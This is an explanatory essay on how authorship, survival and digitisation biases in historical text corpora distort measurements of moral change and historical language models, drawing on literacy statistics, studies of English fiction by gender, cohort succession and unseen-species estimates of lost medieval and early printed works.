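# Authorship and survivorship bias in historical texts used to model moral change

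## From people's moral views to the text a model reads

Moral change is a shift over time in what the members of a society approve of, tolerate or condemn. Systematic opinion polling goes back less than a century, so researchers studying earlier periods depend largely on historical corpora, which are machine-readable collections of texts from the past. Some count how often moral words occur in a corpus each year and treat changes in the counts as a sign of changing values. Others use the corpus to build a historical language model, a program trained to predict text from a past period, which can then generate answers to questions in the manner of the time. A few extrapolate a measured trend to predict values at a later date.

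All of this work uses texts by a minority of the people alive at the time, and only part of what they wrote survives in digital form. How much this biases a claim depends on whom the claim is about and whether the mix of authors changes over the period. A corpus written almost entirely by one social class can still represent that class fairly. But if other classes begin to publish, a researcher may mistake the change in who is writing for a change in people's moral views.

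### The chain of selection

Suppose that a farm labourer in Somerset in 1680 thought it wrong to beat a servant. For that opinion to reach a language model today, he had to put it in writing or find someone who would. A printer had to publish it, a library had to keep a copy for three centuries, and someone had to scan the copy. Software then had to read the old type correctly, and the people assembling the corpus had to let the result past their filters. Most opinions drop out at the start, because most people in 1680 could not write, and those who could did not always write what they thought. (*Text as Data*, a textbook on the analysis of documents, has the name "incentive bias" for problems of this last kind.)

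Authorship bias is the difference between the views of those who wrote and published and the views of the whole population. Its first cause is illiteracy. For England before the nineteenth century, the usual evidence of literacy is whether people could sign their names. Cressy (1977), in *Levels of Illiteracy in England, 1530–1730*, looked for signatures on church court witness statements, wills, marriage licences and public declarations. According to Hailwood's summary of such evidence in *‘The Rabble that Cannot Read’?*, roughly 30% of men and 10% of women could sign in the seventeenth century. Almost all gentlemen could, compared with about 60% of tradesmen and of yeomen (wealthier farmers), and 15% to 20% of labourers and poorer farmers.

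These numbers are rough. In the diocese of Norwich in the 1630s, Cressy found 32% of yeomen illiterate when he used court statements and 61% when he used wills. Place also made a large difference. In London, the share of women who could not sign fell from 90% to 52% by the 1690s.

Counting signatures also underestimates how many people could read. Schools taught reading before writing, and many poor children left at seven or eight, about when writing lessons began. But some people who could use a pen could not read. Hailwood (2023), in *The Rabble that Can Write*, describes Frances Coward, a Somerset widow who put her initials to a will and testified in 1680 that she could neither read nor write. Only 2% of the marks and signatures in his sample were indistinct scrawls, so most people had at least some practice with a quill. The threshold that matters for studying a corpus is higher, though,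 because being able to sign a petition did not equip a villager to publish a sermon.

Later censuses asked about literacy directly. The National Center for Education Statistics' *120 Years of American Education* (1993) puts illiteracy among people aged 14 and over in the United States at 20.0% in 1870, five years after the abolition of slavery. The rate was 11.5% among white people and 79.9% in the category "Black and other". In India the gap between men and women was more extreme. The Census of India's *Crude Literacy Rates* puts literacy in 1901 at 5.35% overall, 9.83% for males and 0.60% for females. These crude rates include small children, so adult rates were somewhat higher. Still, only about six in every thousand women and girls could have written anything in their own hand. The overall crude rate was 16.67% in 1951 and first exceeded 50% in the 2001 census.

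Publishing narrowed the group much further. In 1838, 81 people published fiction in the British Isles, and biographical records give the father's occupation for 58 of them. Forty-eight came from the landed gentry, the professions or merchant families. The other ten were all men, nine of them the sons of tradesmen, farmers or craftsmen and one the son of a labourer. Between 2% and 18% of the population had fathers in the first group, depending on where one draws the line between classes. These 58 writers were therefore between 5 and 42 times as likely as people in general to come from such a family. Even the low end is a severe imbalance, though the writers whose fathers' occupations are unknown may have had humbler origins.

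Survivorship bias is the difference between what people wrote and what others kept, when the chance of being kept depends on the text or its author. A copyist who chooses what to copy changes the mix of opinions in a collection, whereas a fire that destroys books at random only makes the collection smaller. *Attribution Bias in Philosophical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) takes an example from the work of the Sanskrit scholar Sheldon Pollock. From about the beginning of the Common Era, royal patrons and political elites supported the copying of Sanskrit texts on a larger scale than the copying of texts in Prakrit, Pali and the vernaculars. As a result, more Sanskrit texts survive, in more widespread manuscript traditions. A count of surviving texts would therefore overstate the place of Sanskrit authors in Indian thought, regardless of how their contemporaries regarded them.

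This bias is probably much smaller for nineteenth-century printed books, because most titles survive somewhere. Riddell and Bassett (2020), in *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, point out that print runs often reached thousands of copies and that British law required publishers to deposit new books in certain libraries.

Digitisation bias is the difference between the texts that survive and those that were scanned, read correctly by software and admitted to a corpus. Measuring it requires a list of everything that could have been scanned, and such lists are rare. Riddell and Bassett had complete bibliographies of the novels first published in the British Isles in 1836 and 1838. They took all 94 novels from 1838 and a random 32 from 1836, and searched four large digital libraries for a scan of each first edition. They found one for 106 of the 126, or 84%. The rate was 95% for novels by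 men in two or more volumes, the more prestigious format, and 68% for novels by women in a single volume.

Riddell and Bassett point out that libraries may never have acquired the missing books, or may have owned them but not scanned them. The British Library's collection allows a partial test, since by law the library should have received every novel. Among its single-volume novels, the scanning rate did not differ visibly between those by men and those by women. This is weak evidence that the gap between men and women arose from what other libraries chose to collect. The British Library had also scanned none of the multivolume novels of 1836, which Riddell and Bassett could not explain.

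The effect on the overall balance of male and female novelists is small compared with the skew in their class origins. A random sample of 200 novels from the digital libraries would include an estimated 74 or so by women, against 79 if the sample came from everything published. For British fiction of the 1830s, at least, far more was lost before publication than after it.

Novels are an easy case, because they are printed, catalogued and popular with libraries. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), a review of methods, warns that digitisation is uneven across regions, institutions and genres, and that recent decades often dominate a corpus while earlier ones are sparse. The review also lists errors in optical character recognition (OCR), the software conversion of page images into text. A word the software garbles is missing from every later count. Researchers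 often cannot describe how the texts were selected. *How we do things with words* (2019) gives the example of a newspaper collection whose users cannot learn why its makers digitised some papers and not others.

In the last step, people who build language models commonly discard text that a filter scores as low quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The filter gave higher scores to text resembling mainstream news and Wikipedia, and so to authors from wealthy, urban and educated backgrounds, though background explained only a small part of the variation in scores. The study shows that a filter can select by class without anyone intending it, but it examined modern writing and gives no estimate for historical text.

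After this many steps, the text a model reads can come from a very narrow source. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes 97.68% of its training text from a set of scanned books in Harvard Library's collections, which lean towards American publications.

### Three target populations

These biases can be measured only against a target population, meaning the people or texts that a claim is about. Work on moral change tends to move between three targets. The first is the whole population, for example all adults in England in 1850. The second is the reading public, which was larger than the group who wrote but smaller than the nation. The third is published discourse, meaning the books, newspapers and pamphlets themselves, regardless of who read them.

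A corpus can represent published books well but readers and the wider population poorly. *Common Library 1.0* (Riddell, Bassett and colleagues, 2019) samples 75 Victorian novels from a bibliography of 15,322 published in the British Isles between 1837 and 1901, matching the whole bibliography's mix of publication years and its shares of male and female authors. Within the limits of 75 books, researchers can use it with some confidence to study how published novels treated divorce or drink. It is a weaker guide to the reading public, because an obscure novel counts for as much as a widely read one, and historians seldom know the print runs that would let them correct for this. It is a poor sample of what Victorians in general thought. If novelists later in the reign came from families anything like those of the 1838 group, even a perfectly representative set of novels would reproduce the novelists'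 class imbalance.

Disagreement about historical language models is partly about the same distinction. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cites some behavioural scientists' hope that a model will reproduce the "collective mentality" of historical people. It also cites a doubt that modelling texts produces a model of the minds that wrote them. The hope, as its proponents word it, covers only people whose writings went into the model, so it excludes the Somerset labourer. The test itself has the more modest aim of measuring whether a model can answer as, for instance, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would have done. That concerns published discourse, so the answers can be checked against old magazines.

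### Changing views and changing shares

A corpus can give the wrong level of approval for some practice and still give the right trend. It can also do the reverse, and a little arithmetic shows when. Divide the authors into groups. Let w_g(t) be the share of the text at time t that comes from group g, and v_g(t) the average view in that group's texts, on a scale where 0 is complete disapproval and 1 complete approval. The average that a researcher measures is

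m(t) = Σ_g w_g(t) · v_g(t)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Between an earlier date 1 and a later date 2, the change in m splits exactly into two parts:

m(2) − m(1) = Σ_g w̄_g · [v_g(2) − v_g(1)] + Σ_g v̄_g · [w_g(2) − w_g(1)]

A bar marks the average of a quantity over the two dates. The first sum is the part due to groups changing their views, and the second is the part due to groups taking up more or less of the text. Composition change is a shift over time in the mix of authors, genres or sources in a corpus. It contributes to the second sum and can produce a trend even if no group changed its views.

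Suppose group A's approval of some practice is 0.8, group B's is 0.2, and neither ever changes. Group A makes up 10% of the population but at first writes nearly all the books. Then schooling spreads, printing gets cheaper, and more members of group B publish.

| Period | A's share of the text | Approval measured in the text | Approval in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 0.77 | 0.26 |
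| Middle | 80% | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Late | 50% | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The early figure is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, and the others are calculated the same way. Measured approval falls by 0.27 over the whole span. Changing views contribute nothing to this fall, and changing shares account for all of it: 0.8 × (−0.45) + 0.2 × 0.45 = −0.27. A historian with only the texts would conclude that moral views had changed greatly, and anyone who extrapolated the series would predict further change.

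Measured approval starts 0.51 above the truth and ends 0.24 above it, so the corpus becomes more representative while producing a false trend. If A had kept its 95% throughout, measured approval would have stayed 0.51 too high, but the trend would have been correctly flat.

A corpus can also mislead when each group's share of the text stays the same. If A still writes 95% of the text and B's approval rises from 0.2 to 0.6, approval in the population rises from 0.26 to 0.62, but the measured figure rises only from 0.77 to 0.79. The corpus misses most of the change because the people who changed their minds wrote only 5% of the text.

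A change in shares is not always an error, either. Illiteracy in the American category "Black and other" fell from 79.9% in 1870 to 16.4% in 1930, and the National Center for Education Statistics attributes much of the early improvement to turnover, as former slaves who had had no chance of schooling died and younger people who had often had some took their place. The population became more literate, even though the rate could have fallen a long way without any adult learning to read. The second sum misleads only when shares change in the corpus but do not change in the same way in the target population. The fall from 0.77 to 0.50 in the example is therefore a correct result about published discourse, but it would be a mistake to report it as a finding about everyone.

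Applying the split to a real corpus requires knowing who wrote each text, and that information is often missing. According to *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015), the public version of that collection has no information about individual books or their authors, so its users cannot compute any social group's share. Also, v_g averages only over the members of a group who published, and they may have been unusual members. Thomas Carlyle, one of the few novelists of 1838 from a poor family, was a mason's son whose father sent him to university to train for the ministry. Reweighting, which counts under-represented groups more heavily and over-represented ones less, would give Carlyle's opinions more weight to represent masons' families, although most of their sons did not attend university.

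## Women authors in two centuries of English fiction

Novels usually carry an author's name, and a first name is a fair guide to gender. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) used names to trace women's share of authorship across 104,000 works, most of them dated between 1780 and 2007. The share fell from roughly 50% of titles in 1850 to roughly 25% in 1950. Few scholars had expected a decline, because women gained the vote in Britain and the United States during this period.

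### The library and the names

Most of the texts came from HathiTrust, a digital library of some 17 million volumes, about half of them in English, drawn mainly from American academic libraries. Librarians began to record genre only towards the end of the twentieth century, so a catalogue search for "fiction" would miss more than half of the fiction published before 1900. The researchers used volumes that people had sorted by hand to train a program to recognise fiction from clues such as vocabulary, punctuation and the number of words on a line. Underwood, Kimutis and Witte (2020), in *NovelTM Datasets for English-Language Fiction, 1700-2009*, estimate that programs of this kind missed 9% to 14% of the fiction in HathiTrust, and that about 9% of what they selected is not fiction.

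A second program inferred the authors' gender by comparing their names with United States census records. It had trouble with ambiguous and non-European names, pseudonyms and joint authors. The 2018 article gives error rates for characters' gender but not for authors' gender. Labelling by hand gives a rough idea of how accurate anyone could be. When pairs of trained readers labelled the same authors for the 2020 datasets, they agreed 95% of the time, and in about half of the disagreements one reader had entered "unknown".

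Random mistakes in labeling gender would make a real decline look slightly smaller, but would not produce a false one. If the program mislabeled 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women, a true share of 50% women would still be measured as 50%, but a true share of 25% would be measured as 27.5%. To produce a false decline, the errors would have to shift in one direction over time, for example if women in 1950 used initials or men's names much more often than women in 1850 had.

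### Library buying or publishing?

Academic libraries might have caused the decline by buying fewer and fewer of the novels that women published. To test this, Underwood and colleagues turned to *Publishers Weekly*, a trade journal that has listed new American books since 1873. They sampled the fiction from four years and judged each author's gender themselves, which also gave them a check on the program. Only 56% of the sampled works were in HathiTrust. According to the 2020 report, HathiTrust holds a little over half of the journal's fiction for the nineteenth century and under a quarter for the twentieth. If library buying had caused the decline, it should have been weaker or absent in the journal's lists, but it was, if anything, steeper. The samples were small and their error bars wide, but the result makes it unlikely that libraries created the trend. The journal's yearly bestseller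 lists also show fewer women in 1950–1970 than in the first half of the century.

Libraries influenced some of the details. There is a suspiciously sharp dip at 1923, when American copyright begins to restrict what libraries can put online. In 2020 Underwood and colleagues also compared a random sample of titles with one weighted towards books that libraries held in many copies. Women's share was slightly lower in the weighted sample between 1870 and 1950, as expected if librarians and reprint publishers favoured men a little, but the gap was well within sampling error. The decline appears among both American and British authors.

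The date and level from which women's share fell are less certain than the fall itself. The 2020 report puts the peak in the late nineteenth century, not around 1850, and the *Publishers Weekly* check cannot cover the years before 1873. For the 1830s, Underwood and colleagues cite the sociologists Gaye Tuchman and Nina Fortin, who held that at least half of all novelists before 1840 were women. The complete bibliographies that Riddell and Bassett used imply that women wrote nearer 40% of British novels in 1836 and 1838. The late-Victorian part of the decline is also disputed. Ellen Miller Casey studied the reviews in one London weekly, *The Athenaeum*, and found little evidence that men were steadily pushing women out.

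Tuchman and Fortin argue that men moved into novel-writing as its pay and prestige improved, while other intellectual careers opened to women. HathiTrust's holdings outside fiction, which are mostly nonfiction, are consistent with the second part of this explanation. Women's share of them grew enormously over the two centuries, with a pause in the middle of the twentieth. Women's share of fiction may therefore have fallen until about 1940 partly because women were moving into other kinds of writing. After 1940 both shares fell and then rose steeply. A study that used fiction alone to measure women's standing would show it falling during decades when it was rising.

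### What the falling share does to a trend

The same study provides real figures for the arithmetic of changing shares. The program BookNLP identifies the characters in a novel and collects the verbs they perform, the adjectives that describe them and the things they possess. Of the characters it labelled as women, 94.7% were women, and it found 83.1% of all the women characters. It cannot handle first-person narrators, because "I" has no gender. The researchers used its output to calculate women's share of the words describing men or women. This share measures attention rather than approval, but someone might use a figure like it as a sign of how much a society valued women.

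*The Gender Balance of Fiction, 1800-2007* (Underwood and Bamman, 2016), an earlier report on the project, gives the levels for this measure. The table shows them alongside women's share of authorship.

| | Mid-nineteenth century | 1950s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction titles by women | about 50% | about 25% | back to the nineteenth-century peak |
| Character description devoted to women | 40% or more | about 30% | nearly back to the nineteenth-century level |

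A rough calculation suggests that changing authorship, shown in the first row, accounts for something like a third to a half of the fall in the second row. Men gave women only a quarter to a third of the description in their novels, while women divided it much more equally, and this gap hardly changed in two hundred years. If men consistently gave women 29%, the middle of their range, and women gave them an assumed 45%, then a drop in women's share of titles from 50% to 25% would lower the average from 37% to 33%, or 4 of the about 10 percentage points in the measured fall. Other values that fit the researchers' account, such as 33% and 45% or 25% and 50%, give 3 to 6 points. The calculation treats all novels as equally long.

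The rest has to come from changes within each group, and Underwood and colleagues did find some. Between about 1860 and 1970, the space given to women characters shrank slightly in books by men and in books by women. The researchers are cautious about the cause, but they mention the masculine ideals of modernist writers and the displacement of domestic novels by Westerns, detective stories and adventure, which would itself be a change of composition, this time in genre. The trend was a poor basis for prediction because it reversed around 1970, after running for a century.

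Changes in authorship can also alter the patterns of moral language in a corpus. In a brief and tentative comparison, Underwood and colleagues found that women writers tended to apply "conscience", "busy" and "endeavoured" to women characters, whereas in men's books these words were more typical of men. As the share of fiction written by women fell, "conscience" would have become more associated with male characters across the corpus even if no novelist had changed how they used it. This can distort the results of methods that infer a moral word's meaning from the words around it.

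A change in the mix of authors can work against a trend, which makes the trend more credible. The researchers trained models to predict a character's gender from about 54 words of description, after removing obviously gendered words such as "girlhood" and "husband". Accuracy fell from roughly 76% in the mid-nineteenth century to 66% in the early twenty-first, so writers were describing men and women in increasingly similar terms. Accuracy was on average 2.5 percentage points lower for characters written by women, so a 25-point fall in women's share of authorship should have raised overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. The change in authorship up to 1950 therefore cannot explain the decline in accuracy.

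If men and women write about something in the same way, the share of books by each doesn't affect trends in how it is written about. In *Gender and Literary Geography*, Evans and Wilkens (2025) found only modest differences between the places men and women wrote about in over 20,000 books published in Britain between 1800 and 2009. Changes in the gender of authors therefore probably have little effect on trends in literary geography, though changes in their class or nationality might.

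### Authorship in newer collections

Work on other collections suggests that the share of women among authors commonly changes over time. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) took 1,000 author names for each year of the twentieth century from the catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to infer gender. Men made up 92% of authors in 1944 and 66% in 1998, a shift of 26 points, which is as large as the one in English fiction. Most of the authors were too obscure to look up, so the researchers tested the model on public lists of Japanese names, and its accuracy on the authors themselves is unknown.

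*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) describes language models that researchers fine-tuned on books from particular decades, beginning with the 1950s, to compare the biases of each period. Men outnumber women among the books' authors, though by less in recent decades, and most of the authors are white, Christian and heterosexual. Differences between the models' answers may therefore come partly from who wrote the books.

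*MajinBook* (Mazières and Poibeau, 2025) catalogues over 539,000 English-language books, partly to counter the biases of HathiTrust. Mazières and Poibeau matched the holdings of shadow libraries, which are online collections that distribute books without permission, to entries on the reader-review site Goodreads. But they acknowledge that the catalogue reflects present-day selection. An old novel appears in it only if someone recently thought it worth converting to an e-book. If modern readers neglect old books whose morals repel them, a study of moral change based on the catalogue will make the past look more like the present than it was.

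Repeating the HathiTrust work may also become harder. Most twentieth-century fiction is still in copyright, and scholars have relied on the HathiTrust Research Center to analyse books they could not legally download. Choi, Peng and Kang (2026), in *Equitable Metadata for Diverse Voices*, report the retirement of the centre's infrastructure, which they say makes the future of such research uncertain.

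### New authors or changed minds

Even with the mix of men and women held fixed, most of the people writing in 1950 had not been writing in 1900. In the lecture slides *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, Vaisey (2023) contrasts two accounts of how a culture changes. In one, which he calls "active updating", individuals revise their views in response to the mood of the time. In the other, "settled dispositions", people form their outlook early and largely keep it, and the culture changes as the old die and the young replace them. The second process is cohort succession, a cohort being the people born at about the same time.

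Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, tested the two accounts on 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as the vocabulary of the Western or of courtship. They then asked whether an author's year of birth or a book's year of publication better predicted how prominent each topic was in a book. Year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variation that time could explain. Authors changed during their careers, but the pace dropped steeply with age.

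The cohort's part in the change varied a great deal between topics. The study's measure of it is 0.05 for a topic about the Second World War, as expected for an event that affected writers of every age at once. It is 0.81 for a topic the researchers labelled late nineteenth-century moral obligation, but only 0.09 for one they labelled late nineteenth-century sentiment. These figures suggest that the language of duty faded mainly because later-born writers did not take it up, while writers of all ages dropped the language of sentiment together. The topics measure vocabulary, though, and a novelist can stop writing about duty and still believe in it.

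The headline figure is easy to overstate, because age, year of birth and year of publication together explain only about 13% of the variation between individual books in the moral obligation topic, and less in most others. (They would explain more of the variation in yearly averages.) Separating the three influences is also an old problem, described in Vaisey's slides. An author's year of birth plus her age gives the year of publication, so only two of the three are independent, and any estimate of their separate effects depends partly on the model's assumptions. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, a second group's study of 140,000 books from 1870 to 1970, used a method from demography and reached a compatible conclusion, that the turnover of cohorts was a key driver of many literary trends.

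If succession matters this much, a moral trend in fiction is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded of anything. Succession is not necessarily a sampling error, because the population replaces its members too. But it affects how researchers should date a change. A novelist of 45 who published in 1930 may have formed her outlook around 1905, so researchers who look to the late 1920s for the cause of a shift could be off by a generation. Succession also affects extrapolation, because a trend driven by replacement can continue for decades after its cause has gone, then stop once everyone with the older outlook has been replaced.

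Authorship bias also complicates comparisons between generations, because publishers decide which members of a generation become novelists. If authors born in 1900 wrote differently from authors born in 1860, their generations may have differed, or publishers may have picked different sorts of people from each. Underwood and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by restricting their comparison of birth and publication years to 5,572 works by authors who had lived in the United States for much of their careers. But women's share of fiction was also changing, and the comparison could mistake some of that change for an effect of birth year. The researchers also compared early and late books by the same author, which avoids the problem but can show only how much individuals changed, not why newcomers were different.

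## Medieval manuscripts and the estimation of what was lost

Riddell and Bassett could count the novels missing from digital libraries because they had complete bibliographies for two years of publishing. Nobody compiled such a list of medieval literature. Until printing spread in Europe after about 1450, a written story circulated only in handwritten copies, and it was lost if none of them survived. Historians know of some lost works from library catalogues or from allusions in other texts, but many left no trace. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) used a method from ecology to estimate how many works were lost.

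### Estimating the unseen

An ecologist who surveys the butterflies on an island will miss some of the rare species. She can estimate how many from the species she only just found. If many turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably others that she never saw. Kestemont and colleagues treated each medieval work as a species and each surviving copy as a sighting. Their main tool was Chao1, a formula named after the statistician Anne Chao, who took part in the study. If f₁ works survive in exactly one copy and f₂ in exactly two, then

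number of lost works ≥ f₁² / (2 f₂)

In an invented case, scholars know 100 works, 40 of them from a single copy and 20 from two. At least 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 works are lost, so there were at least 140 originally, and at most 100/140, or about 71%, survive.

Suppose N rare works each leave λ surviving copies on average, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events. Then N·e^(−λ) works would leave no copy, N·λ·e^(−λ) would leave one, and N·(λ²/2)·e^(−λ) would leave two. The formula squares the number with one copy and divides by twice the number with two, which gives N·e^(−λ), the number with none. If λ varies from work to work, the formula underestimates the number of lost works, so its result is a minimum for losses and a maximum for survival, apart from sampling error.

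### Six medieval literatures

Kestemont and colleagues counted surviving heroic and chivalric stories in six languages, such as *Beowulf*, the romances of King Arthur and the Icelandic sagas of knights. They found 799 works in 3,648 copies, including fragments. Since 326 of the works survive in one copy and 143 in two, at least about 370 more must have existed, so at most 68% survive (confidence interval 63% to 74%). An extension of the method estimates how many more copies one would have to find to recover every missing work. It implies that scribes produced some 40,600 copies, of which 9% survive. Historians who compared medieval library catalogues with modern holdings had found a similar survival rate, about 7%, for ordinary manuscripts in the Holy Roman Empire.

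| Language | Known works | Known copies | Works surviving (at most) | Copies surviving (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 176 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 81% | 19% |

The combined survival estimate of 68% is probably too high, because pooling groups with different survival rates can only lower the Chao1 estimate of losses or leave it unchanged. The six separate estimates add up to about 1,290 original works instead of 1,170, which lowers the maximum survival rate to 62%.

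Kestemont and colleagues explain the differences between languages partly by evenness, or how equally the copies were spread across the works. A literature in which every story exists in ten copies can lose most of its manuscripts and still keep most of its stories. French had a few very popular works and a large number of rare ones, so it lost many works. Copies of Icelandic and Irish works were spread more evenly. The researchers compare this with island ecosystems, where species also tend to have populations of more similar size. In their simulations, people who copied from only a few neighbours produced a more even literature than people with many connections.

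They did not test these simulations against historical data, because medieval population sizes and literacy rates are too uncertain. The island comparison only partly fits the table, since German works survived about as well as Icelandic ones, and English works survived worst. This may be partly because the English nobility long read romances in Anglo-Norman, a variety of French. Counting those romances as English works raises the estimated survival rate from 39% to 52%. The English estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because only eight works survive in exactly two copies. Finding second copies of two of the 42 single-copy works would raise it from 39% to 46%.

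### Assumptions, criticism and later models

Chao1 allows copies to have had different chances of surviving, but it assumes that they survived independently of each other and that scholars can agree on what counts as one work. Medieval authors constantly reworked each other's stories, so identifying separate works takes a good deal of judgement. The estimate also depends on the formula. For French, the four estimators that Kestemont and colleagues tried put the survival of works at between 37% and 54%.

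Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) object in *On the Transmission of Texts* that the method ignores time. It treats a manuscript from 1200 and one from 1440 as equivalent sightings, although the older one had more time to be copied and more time to be lost. They instead simulated a process in which each manuscript has a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being lost in every three-month step. Copying stops after 250 years, when printing takes over, and losses continue for another 250. They ran 10,000 imaginary works for each pair of rates and looked for rates whose results matched what scholars observe in French chivalric literature, such as the number of surviving copies per work and the age gap between the oldest and newest copies.

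The best match implies that 40% to 50% of works survive but only about 1% of manuscripts. Chao1 gives maximums of 54% for works and 5% for manuscripts. When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to the simulated manuscripts, whose true losses they knew, it overstated the survival of works by a factor of two. The error on real data may well be smaller, because real copies are distributed among works far more unequally than in the simulation. Both methods indicate that about half or more of French chivalric works are lost.

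Unseen-species methods have since spread to other fields, and *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies them to Gregorian chant.

### A number without contents

Chao1 uses only the number of copies of each work, so it gives the same estimate whether the lost stories praised revenge or condemned it. There is usually no other way to find out which they did. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) points out that if no outside record mentions a lost item, nobody can know that it existed.

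The estimate limits how wrong a measurement could be. If half of the 799 surviving works approve of private vengeance, the original share could be anywhere from 34% (if none of the 370 lost works did) to 66% (if all of them did). The true range could be wider, because 370 is a minimum. A change of ten percentage points between two centuries would be well within the possible error, unless there were reasons to think losses had little to do with content.

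A researcher could narrow the range by sorting the surviving works by their moral attitudes and applying Chao1 to each group, as Kestemont and colleagues did with languages. But small groups give unreliable estimates, and a viewpoint whose texts have all been lost would not form a group. The study also excludes saints' lives, chronicles, allegories and animal fables, several of which are likely sources of moral teaching, so its survival rates may not apply to them.

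Some evidence suggests that survival differed by genre. *Lost Manuscripts and Extinct Texts* (Camps and Randon-Furling, 2022) used an earlier version of the copying model and estimated that 22% of French epic works survived. The general estimate of about 55% was a better fit for Arthurian and classical romances. The epics, which told of Charlemagne and his warriors, were the older genre.

A steady difference of this size would distort the level of a measurement more than its trend. For example, if epics fell from 80% of new stories to 30%, survival rates of 22% for epics and 55% for other stories would make them fall from 62% to 15% of surviving stories, a drop of 47 points instead of 50. A difference in survival that changes over time is a larger danger. If epics had always made up half of new stories, but only early epics had the lower survival rate, their share would appear to rise from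 29% to 50%.

### Owners and censors

In the 2025 simulation, a manuscript's chances do not depend on its text or owner. Camps and colleagues found that chance explained much, but not all, of the pattern of survival, and the historical figures they gathered show that losses varied widely between owners. In France, many religious houses kept their books until the state seized them for national collections during the Revolution. About 72% of the manuscripts in the French medieval catalogues, which come mostly from such houses, are lost. In England, where Henry VIII closed the monasteries in the 1530s, the figure is 91%. The loss is 92% for the French royal library at the Louvre and 100% for some of the few aristocratic libraries on record.

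These lay collections held more vernacular literature, while the religious houses held mostly Latin religious texts. Religious writing therefore probably survived better, though the evidence is thin and mixed. Of 45 French chivalric manuscripts listed in British catalogues, 82% are lost, a lower rate than for the mostly Latin collections in England. Wealth also mattered. Only 41% of the books in a 1487 catalogue of the dukes of Burgundy's luxurious library have disappeared.

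Legal records, which might show how people applied their moral rules, also survived unevenly. Historians have compared royal registers with surviving documents and estimated that 90% of the original acts of Louis X of France are lost, as are 99% of the judgements of his Parliament, a court of law.

Deliberate destruction depends more directly on what a text says. Kestemont and colleagues mention the religious violence of the Reformation and Counter-Reformation, which destroyed or broke up many libraries. Camps and colleagues put the loss of Maya manuscripts from before the Spanish conquest at close to 100%. Spanish missionaries burned many of them as idolatrous, although fragile materials and political upheaval can also cause losses on that scale. A survival rate for condemned books in general would be hard to calculate, because bans led some owners to burn their copies and others to hide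 them.

Censorship probably makes the growth of dissent and toleration look larger than it was. This is an inference, but arithmetic shows how it could happen. Suppose that a fifth of all texts in every period question the church's teaching, and that under censorship these texts are only a quarter as likely to survive as orthodox ones. They would make up 6% of the surviving texts from the censored period and 20% of those from a later, freer one. Their share would appear to more than triple, even though writers produced them at the same rate in both periods.

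### Lost editions and cheap print

Printing made copies more numerous, but whole editions still vanished. *Lost Books* (Bruni and Pettegree, 2016), a collection of studies, includes a comparison by the historian Paul Needham. More than 150 copies survive of the 1492 collected works of the church father St Ambrose. The popular romance *Paris et Vienne* has six known fifteenth-century editions, one surviving in two copies and the other five in one copy each. It would be a remarkable coincidence if every edition of the romance had survived in just one or two copies and none had been lost, so there were probably more.

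The table below compares the Chao1 minimum, calculated from counts in the collection, with projections that Bruni and Pettegree report.

| Editions | Known | In one copy | In two copies | Lost (Chao1 minimum) | Lost (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, fifteenth century | 28,767 | 7,488 | 3,217 | 8,700 | 20,000 |
| In French, 1470–1600 | about 52,000 | 21,119 | 8,165 | 27,300 | 59,000 |
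| Italian chivalric romances, to 1600 | 377 | 206 | 73 | 290 | 600 |

The projections are about double the minimum because they continue the curve of surviving copies down to zero. For example, nearly three times as many Italian romances survive in one copy as in two, so the projection assumes that the number with no surviving copies is nearly three times the number with one. This gives f₁² / f₂, exactly twice the Chao1 figure. There is no strong reason to expect the ratio to stay constant, and Jonathan Green and Frank McIntyre, in the same collection, show that no constant ratio fits the fifteenth-century data as a whole.

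Scholars also dispute whether copies survived independently, since a collector who bound many small items into one volume could save them all. *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* states that the number of lost editions "will always remain indeterminate".

Records from the period suggest different rates of loss. In fifteenth-century German booksellers' advertisements, only 5% to 10% of the titles are now unidentifiable, which suggests modest losses. But the account book of the Ripoli press in Florence, which covers 1476 to 1484, lists about twice as many editions as survive. The simplest explanation is that the two sources cover different goods. The Ripoli press depended heavily on single sheets and other ephemera, and its substantial books survive fairly well.

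Size, language and price all affected survival. Bruni and Pettegree report that large, expensive Latin books lasted best because libraries bought them, often for reference, and readers did not wear them out. Three editions of the programmes that Jesuit schools in Flanders gave away at their plays have vanished for every one that survives. For early Venetian printing, Camps and colleagues cite estimates of the share of individual copies lost that range from 73% for a collection of church law on parchment to 99.3% for popular chivalric books. Ballads and short pamphlets were cheap and flimsy too, so they probably had similar losses, though none of these figures measures them directly.

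A text can survive the loss of some of its editions. If three editions of a romance disappear and a fourth survives, its moral outlook is still in the corpus but has too little weight in a count of editions. If the only edition of a ballad disappears, the text is lost too. Because of both kinds of loss, surviving early print probably makes its period look more learned, pious and sober than the full output of the presses would. Early English Books Online, a digitised collection that researchers have used to train language models, can include only editions that survive in at least one copy.

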